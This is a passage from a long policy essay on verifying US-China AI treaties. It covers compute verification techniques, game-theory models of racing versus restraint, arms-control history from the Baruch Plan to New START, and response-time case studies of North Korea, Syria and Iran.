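Even a perfect sample of the records cannot reveal work the operator left out of them. Baker and colleagues therefore make it a separate task to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing in a known data center.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why power meters are not enough to check declared AI work. The operator controls the chips' clock speeds, idle states and numerical precision, so the same amount of electricity can correspond to different amounts of computing. A meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

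Inspectors could also fill all the memory in a group of chips with random data, leaving no room for hidden work, and then require the chips to return randomly chosen pieces of it immediately. A chip that was secretly storing a model could not answer fast enough, because it would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. The check would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for attached disks. Experiments with this method are at an early stage.

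Inspectors could also try to stop the results of hidden work from leaving a cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts the cluster's outgoing data. A better prediction leaves less room for a concealed message. An operator might still send signals by radio or through the power lines, so inspectors would have to jam or filter those channels.

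Cankaya considers it more realistic to hold such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 127 years. However, the same channel could carry roughly 20 words a second, which is enough to ask a secretly trained model questions. A treaty that forbade even the use of such a model would therefore need stronger barriers or other evidence.

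### What exists and what is missing

| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Governments could start now | Enough staff for continuous monitoring |
| Confidential computing, which shields data while a chip processes it | Recent NVIDIA chips include it | Protection against the most capable governments |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and security agencies use ordinary versions | A version tested against attack by two rival states |
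| Exact re-running | A demonstration on a small model | Faster software |
| Sealed room with rival computers | A design that uses mostly familiar components | A working, attack-tested example |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tests on models with up to 13 billion weights | Lower cost and exact rounding |
| Treaty-grade security inside chips | Commercial security features | Redesigned chips, and replacements for insecure ones |

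Ordinary inspections are the most mature part of verification, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible.

Confidential computing is more developed than most of the other technical tools. OpenMined, a non-profit, showed with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic that organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on private data without revealing that data to each other. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to withstand a determined American or Chinese attack. Cankaya is more sceptical of any chip that rivals would both have to trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can corrupt a chip without adding any parts, by altering the chemical treatment of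 its silicon, and that the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of detailed rules for AI weapons to remain limited even then. Their estimate is optimistic despite some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers and that treaties will have to cover secret military work. It depends on governments paying for the verification effort, and many of the parts needed were still prototypes or designs in 2026.

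In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a joint assessment titled *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. Inspections are an example of the first, zero-knowledge proofs of the second, and network taps or a shared data center of the third. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust. This matters because a method that only one government had examined would give the other little assurance.

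### Telling inspectors as little as possible

Managed access in chemical plants relies on hosts covering equipment and papers. Daley wants a stricter standard for AI, which he calls filterability. Inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question and as little else as possible, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much information six narrow verification tasks leak and found ways to reduce it. He cautions that success on these tasks does not prove that a whole treaty system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

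*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a possible system in which an AI auditor reads private files inside protected hardware and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a limit of 100 questions caps the leak at 200 bits, which is too little to copy a program or a model.

The number of bits revealed is a poor measure of how much a secret is worth. Thirty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one item among a billion, and a single answer could tell a rival whether a laboratory had adopted a particular training method. Questions therefore need limits on their subject as well as their number. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree in advance on a narrow set of claims to check. Amodo has a commercial interest because it develops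 verification equipment, but the advice makes sense regardless.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by contrast, the technical body would not filter or withhold information from the American and Chinese governments, which would each run their own verification effort. Both governments could then judge the evidence for themselves, but each would also learn more about the other.

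### Three inspections or seven

Even if engineers solved all these problems, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, as they did when the United States insisted on seven test-ban inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

If seismologists recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret nuclear test, inspectors who visited three of the sites at random would have a 15 per cent chance of choosing the right one. Seven visits would raise the chance to 35 per cent. If five of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60 per cent with three visits and 92 per cent with seven. Whether 60 per cent is good enough depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how much the additional visits would expose.

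Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians use this kind of uncertainty. A country could weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by conducting it in a large underground cavity, but the technique's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the technique would be and what would happen to a country caught using it.

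Opponents of an AI agreement could raise many similar objections, such as that a chip could be changed undetectably, a radio signal could be too weak to measure, or a training run could be split among many sites. Some of these objections will identify real flaws, but Daley expects others to be attempts to block the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

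Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, so its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying. The rival's politicians use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which renews the fear of spying.

Better AI can speed up the cycle, because software that analyses compliance records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government may therefore limit access by assuming the worst about what the software could reveal.

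In the simplified model, this happens when monitoring technology raises $e$, the cost of exposure, faster than it raises $d$, the chance of detection. Suppose the inspecting side needs a 40 per cent chance of detection. With the earlier figures, both sides would accept any access between 0.4 and 0.5. If new software doubles $d$ but triples $e$, the inspecting side needs access of only 0.2, but the host will accept no more than about 0.17, so no deal is possible. If the software doubles $d$ and leaves $e$ unchanged, the acceptable range widens to between 0.2 and 0.5.

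Sealed evaluation could produce the second result, because better software inside the room would catch more violations without sending more information out. It could also re-examine old records for tricks that earlier versions had missed. Daley's argument therefore applies more strongly to systems that give raw data to the inspecting government than to those that release only a verdict.

His argument still has some force. The sealed room contains computers that the rival built, and they process the operator's most valuable data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit just by causing a deliberate fault, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. Intelligence agencies could also combine the official verdicts with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip purchases, and no treaty can control what they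 infer.

Daley proposes that a technical body test how much the system leaks under repeated questions, and that the parties limit how long inspectors keep data. This limit can be reconciled with Cankaya's plan to re-examine old records if inspectors hold only hashes and the operator keeps the contents, although the operator then has to guard a large archive of its own secrets.

Daley also wants experts from both sides to test possible ways of cheating, using assumptions agreed in advance and publishing the uncertainty in their results. He thinks they would need to work in much shorter cycles than the test-ban seismologists did, and that the work could begin unofficially. He expects his remedies to slow the feedback loop but not break it.

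Testing could at least give the political argument some firm numbers by showing what each standard would allow a cheat to do. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would take all of Colossus 2 about two and a half days. It would take about eight months if the owner could secretly divert only 1 per cent of the capacity, and more than six years at 0.1 per cent. Governments would still have to choose between those standards. If they chose before negotiations began, opponents would find it harder to raise the standard each time engineers came close to meeting it.

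## Why states accept or refuse limits on a source of power

How much proof a government demands depends partly on how much it wants an agreement. The third premise in the case against AI treaties is that governments will not want them, because no state limits what it regards as a source of power. Leaders' statements offer some support for this. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

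### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 100 points and the other loses 100. If both race, neither can expect to end up ahead. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 1,000 points, and the risk is higher when both race. The table shows one country's expected gain or loss, compared with both holding back, under two beliefs about that risk.

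| | Low risk: 5% if one races, 10% if both do | High risk: 15% if one races, 20% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 50 | −50 |
| Both race | −100 | −200 |
| It holds back alone | −150 | −250 |

If the risk is low, a country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets −100, although each would get 0 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

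If the risk is high, each state does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves his post to chase a hare.

The two columns differ only in what the country believes about the danger. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe passes 10 per cent, because the expected loss then exceeds the value of the lead. Beliefs about the value of the lead matter just as much. If the lead were worth 200 points instead of 100, the high-risk column would also be a prisoner's dilemma.

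In a stag hunt, the two countries mainly need reassurance. With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Wagman has this kind of situation in mind when she makes restraint depend on each side's confidence that the other is constrained. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, so it must also face some penalty for racing.

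The penalty could come from the rival if the two countries face the same choice again with each new generation of models. A country that breaks an agreement in the low-risk case gains 50 once, but loses 100 in every later round if its rival then races too. Cheating leaves it better off only if the chance of each further round is below one in three. A country that expects its first lead to be permanent expects no further rounds, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it.

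### How likely detection has to be

A treaty can add its own penalties for cheating. As with data center inspections, a state can expect no net gain from cheating if the chance of detection is at least $G/(G+L)$, where $G$ is the gain from undetected cheating and $L$ is the loss from detected cheating, both measured against compliance.

In the low-risk case, $G$ is the value of the lead minus 50 points for the risk of catastrophe. In the table, $L$ is 40.

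| Value of the lead | Gain from undetected cheating ($G$) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 56% |
| 200 | 150 | 79% |
| 450 | 400 | 91% |

A country that expects a small advantage from cheating will comply if inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it, but one that expects a lasting monopoly, worth 450 points, would cheat even if that chance were 90 per cent.

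If six independent layers of monitoring gave an 88 per cent chance of detection, they would deter cheating for gains of up to about 300 points. If the layers all shared one blind spot and the chance was only 30 per cent, they would deter cheating only for gains of up to about 17 points. More access would give inspectors a better chance of detecting cheating but would also expose more secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

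Governments could also increase the penalty. With a penalty of 400 points, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a gain of 400. But the gain would be largest for a country with a monopoly on very powerful AI, and that country might be able to ignore sanctions, which would weaken the penalty.

In the high-risk case, $G$ is negative. A government that believed the danger was that great would not need the threat of punishment, but it would still want monitoring to be sure its rival believed the same.

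Nobody can put exact numbers on these quantities, but the condition explains why people who agree about what the verification equipment can do may disagree about whether it is good enough. Horowitz and Kahn, who think the value of AI rises gradually, should accept much weaker verification than someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the contest permanently.

### The case for mutual restraint

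*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, this is true as long as each country trusts the other enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race but would most like to race alone, so restraint is rational only if an agreement removes the advantage of cheating. This part of the argument depends on Martin and Kelly's second article, which covers verifiable constraints.

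The gains from racing may be smaller than they look. A lead would not protect Americans from an accident with an American model, and it may also be hard to keep. Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If the accusation is correct, some of what American companies spend on the race also helps their Chinese competitors.

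China has its own reasons for restraint. It has less access to advanced chips, so an open race is riskier for it than for the United States. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so they might want some limits at home even without a treaty. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

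However, a limit that treats both countries alike on paper may still favour the one that is ahead. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and said pacing it globally would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to slow China down, partly by continuing to restrict its chip purchases. In response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

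In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. The threat would make refusal more expensive for China, but it would work only if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would lift the pressure once they signed.

### The case for staying ahead

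A country that expects to win may prefer an open race even to a treaty that everyone keeps. If a lead is worth $A$ points and a country has a chance $w$ of winning it, the country's expected result when both race in the low-risk case is

$$wA - (1-w)A - 100 = (2w-1)A - 100$$

For a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning a lead worth 100 points, the result is −40, so it should still prefer a treaty. If the lead is a monopoly worth 450, the result is +170 and the treaty looks like a bad bargain. Game theorists call this deadlock. Better inspection cannot resolve it, because the leader objects to the limit itself and is not worried about cheating.

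Deadlock can occur even when neither country is certain of victory. If a monopoly is worth 450 points, any country that puts its own chances above about 61 per cent will prefer to race. Both countries can be this confident at the same time. At least one must be overestimating its chances, but it may not find out until the race is nearly over.

American officials often talk as if the country is in this position. Trump says the United States is "leading China, and all others", and that regulating AI could let China overtake it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, a limit on American companies would weaken that defence while Chinese developers carried on, perhaps in secret.

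Export controls are one way to protect a lead without a treaty. They don't require China's consent or the admission of foreign inspectors to American data centers. The most advanced NVIDIA chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centers outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind".

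Smugglers have moved many chips past the export controls, as Epoch AI's estimate shows. Governments can also bargain the controls away. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that by May 2026 the United States had eased some limits on chips, including the H200, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. More fundamentally, export controls do nothing about an accident in the country that imposes them. They may also make a treaty less likely, because a leading country that thinks they are working will be more confident of staying ahead.

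Another alternative is deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, for fear that the rival might use it to dominate them or lose control of it. They could hack the project, corrupt its training run, sabotage its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its strategy also includes controls to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and more domestic chip manufacturing.

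Deterrence has advantages over a treaty. It doesn't need trust or ratification, and it reduces the value of racing, since a state may lose its whole project just before it succeeds. But a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't discovered. Even if the cheat lost 400 points to sabotage, the same condition would require a 50 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating for a gain of 400, and nobody would have a legal right to inspect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept part of this point, and recommend more transparency and AI-assisted inspections to keep the stand-off stable.

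States would also have to decide which projects justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would recognise, whereas this version threatens a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Governments have sometimes struck weaker states' programmes, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They have been more careful with major powers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. A treaty could make deterrence safer by defining in advance which projects are forbidden.

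### From the Baruch Plan to New START

When Bernard Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The proposed international authority would have owned or managed everything from uranium mines onward, and no country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. Days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterward.

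In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Neither order of steps suited both countries. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its work while the Americans still had bombs, and American scientists would still have known how to make more after the United States destroyed them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. The episode is good evidence for the third premise, and it resembles an AI agreement in which the leader keeps its best models while everyone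 else stops.

States do sometimes accept limits on an important source of power. In a 1922 treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild the others, but Congress did not want to pay for a naval race, and the American delegation offered to scrap most of the new ships under construction. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the others promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Resentment of the ratio grew in Japan, which gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

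In this case, a likely winner chose not to race, and a rival accepted second place for more than a decade. Battleships were the main measure of naval power at the time, but they were also extremely expensive and easy to count. AI companies have been willing to pay for their own race, so Washington has less budgetary reason to stop it.

Soviet-American arms control became easier once neither country could win a nuclear war. By the early 1970s each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so a few hundred more missiles would gain either side little. Their 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, because the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries kept adding them. An AI treaty that limited only the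 size of training runs might similarly shift competition to better algorithms or to more computing power for running models.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The two countries accepted unequal cuts because both would end up with none of these missiles.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. This left the two largest nuclear arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The latest US-China summit ends with Xi and Trump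 claiming progress*, 2026). Critics of AI treaties can fairly point out that the two governments let their last limits lapse even though they had decades of practice at inspecting and counting each other's weapons.

Trump wants a new nuclear arms agreement that includes China. According to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000. A freeze at current numbers would keep China's arsenal far smaller than the other two, and an equal ceiling would either let China build thousands more warheads or require very large cuts from the other two countries. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue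 on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same difficulty if a third country caught up.

### Danger, symmetry and inspection

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tests whether governments insist on the closest inspections for the worst weapons, as they would if they weighed only the danger. It takes 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden and scores each from 0 to 100 on six features of its verification. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access count most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. The inspectors' independence and the rules on national technical means count for less.

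| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992), on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971), on nuclear weapons under the sea | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher on verification than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter somewhat. But Open Skies scored above the high-risk average, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored far below it. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal power to demand inspections and equal reasons to want them. Agreements among many states have weaker verification, even for equally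 dangerous weapons.

The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly. Iran was much weaker than the powers it negotiated with, and it accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. This suggests that pressure and rewards can also produce strong verification. That is encouraging for Salib's strategy, though China has far more economic power than Iran.

The companion study that found no oversight in nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements, by a different group under Wan, also found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of them New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. Yet they also say that the most durable systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, which sounds more like fear than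 trust.

Both studies came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 people worked with the same data, so their findings are best treated as suggestive. The researchers chose the scores' weights themselves, and their online tool shows how the rankings change with different ones. Political symmetry is not among the six features. The researchers inferred its importance from which treaties ranked highest, and 31 agreements are too few to separate symmetry from other things those treaties shared, such as having only two parties.

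Symmetry would be harder to establish for AI than for missiles. The United States leads in chips, while China is spreading cheaper open models around the world. Governments would have to agree how much of one advantage offsets the other, as they did with launchers and bombers in 1972.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not yet about limiting it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI. The United States had made no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Global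 Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical apart from the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text did not use it.

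The governments also stressed different things. China's account of the leaders' meeting said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must remain under human control. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to make the two leading AI powers more transparent to each other. Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with the dialogue with the United States continuing alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

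Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Lonergan notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's development of AI. She therefore classes them not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Such steps sometimes come before firmer limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, shortly before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but took another nine years to limit their missiles.

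On 10 November Bessent said that the next meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on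 "super intelligence", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither account describes a formal session of the dialogue, an exchange on testing or any use of the incident channel.

As Bessent describes it, the military pledge limits how states use AI but not how powerful they make it. He said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". Both governments probably give up little by making it, since neither has much reason to want a machine to start a war. It would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders cannot tell whether an officer seriously considered a strike or just approved what the software suggested.

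The competition has continued. The Commerce Department announced its tighter chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on the day of the meeting Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce.

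## Responding to a breach in time

Governments that want an agreement and can detect a breach may still respond too late. The fourth premise in the case against AI treaties is that nobody can respond to a breach before the violator has benefited from it. Testing this premise requires comparing response time with breakout time, the time a violator needs to get the forbidden result.

### Four stages and a deadline

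A response has four stages. Monitors notice something wrong, investigators work out whether it is a breach, governments decide what to do about it, and someone carries out the decision. The response comes in time if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{investigate}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{breakout}}$$

The IAEA's timeliness goals follow similar reasoning, but they cover only the first stage.

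Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days. Inspectors who visit every 90 days will arrive, on average, 45 days after it starts. The table compares these inspections with continuous reporting by data centers. The stage lengths are illustrative.

| | Inspections every 90 days | Continuous reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 45 days on average | 1 day |
| Investigation | 30 days | 10 days |
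| Decision | 30 days | 10 days |
| Governments are ready to act | Day 105 | Day 21 |
| Position of the run | Finished 15 days earlier | 69 days left |

With quarterly inspections, governments would be ready in time only if inspectors arrived in the first 30 days of a run, or about one run in three. Faster detection helps most. If data centers reported continuously but governments still took 30 days to investigate and 30 to decide, they would be ready on day 61. These figures assume that monitors never miss a run and that governments keep to their schedule.

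Any action has to fit within the remaining 69 days. Cutting a data center's power takes minutes if its owner cooperates, whereas sanctions can take years to cause economic harm. Stopping the training run leaves a partly trained model that the developer could copy and finish elsewhere, so inspectors would also need to secure the saved versions.

Breakout time also depends on how many chips the cheat has. With five times as many chips, the same run would take 18 days and finish before even the faster system had produced a decision. A treaty could lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips can be used for one job, but that would also slow permitted work.

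Some laws already set reporting deadlines close to one day. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that New York's RAISE Act gives AI developers about 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. But such laws rely on companies to report their own incidents. Under a treaty, the data would have to reach the other side even when the developer and its government both wanted to hide it.

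### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, which should give other states time to react, but North Korea said its withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had suspended an earlier notice, given in 1993, with one day left to run.

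The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003, 33 days after the announcement. The Council discussed the matter on 9 April but took no action. China opposed pressuring its neighbour, and a military strike would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Talks among six countries began that August. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, promised in September to give them up, and tested one on 9 October 2006.

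The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test and three years and nine months after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better monitoring would have changed little, because North Korea had openly broken the inspectors' seals on its nuclear facilities.

### Syria, 2013 to 2021

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. UN inspectors, already in the city to investigate earlier allegations, confirmed on 16 September that sarin had been used. By then the United States had threatened airstrikes, Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September, 37 days after the attack. Syria declared about 1,300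 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

Syria had kept some of its weapons. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later, and in October a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the parties to the Convention voted to let the OPCW name culprits itself, and in April 2020 its new investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for other sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017.

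In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, and gave it 90 days to put this right. Syria missed the deadline, and the parties suspended its voting rights in April 2021, four years after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) adds that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

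The Syrian case includes failures of both detection and response. From 2014, inspectors had doubts about Syria's chemical weapons declaration but could not find what was missing. After 2017 the evidence was strong, but the Security Council could not act on it. The Council had moved quickly in 2013, when Russia wanted a deal that would prevent American airstrikes.

### Iran, 2015 to 2026

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 was designed around the time needed to respond to a breach. It limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that producing enough material for one bomb would take about a year. If another party complained of a breach, the dispute procedure would take about 35 days, and UN sanctions could return 30 days after that. On paper, sanctions could therefore return about ten months before Iran had enough material for a bomb.

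The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and restored its own sanctions. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits openly, and the IAEA confirmed the first excess the same day. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, and soon afterwards it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By 2025 a 30-day procedure was too slow. American intelligence thought Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week, though building the weapon would take longer.

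On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure to restore UN sanctions, which returned a month later, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

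Inspections have barely resumed. Iran signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 to restart them, but cancelled it on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were among the places hit. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the two governments missed their 17 August deadline for a nuclear agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

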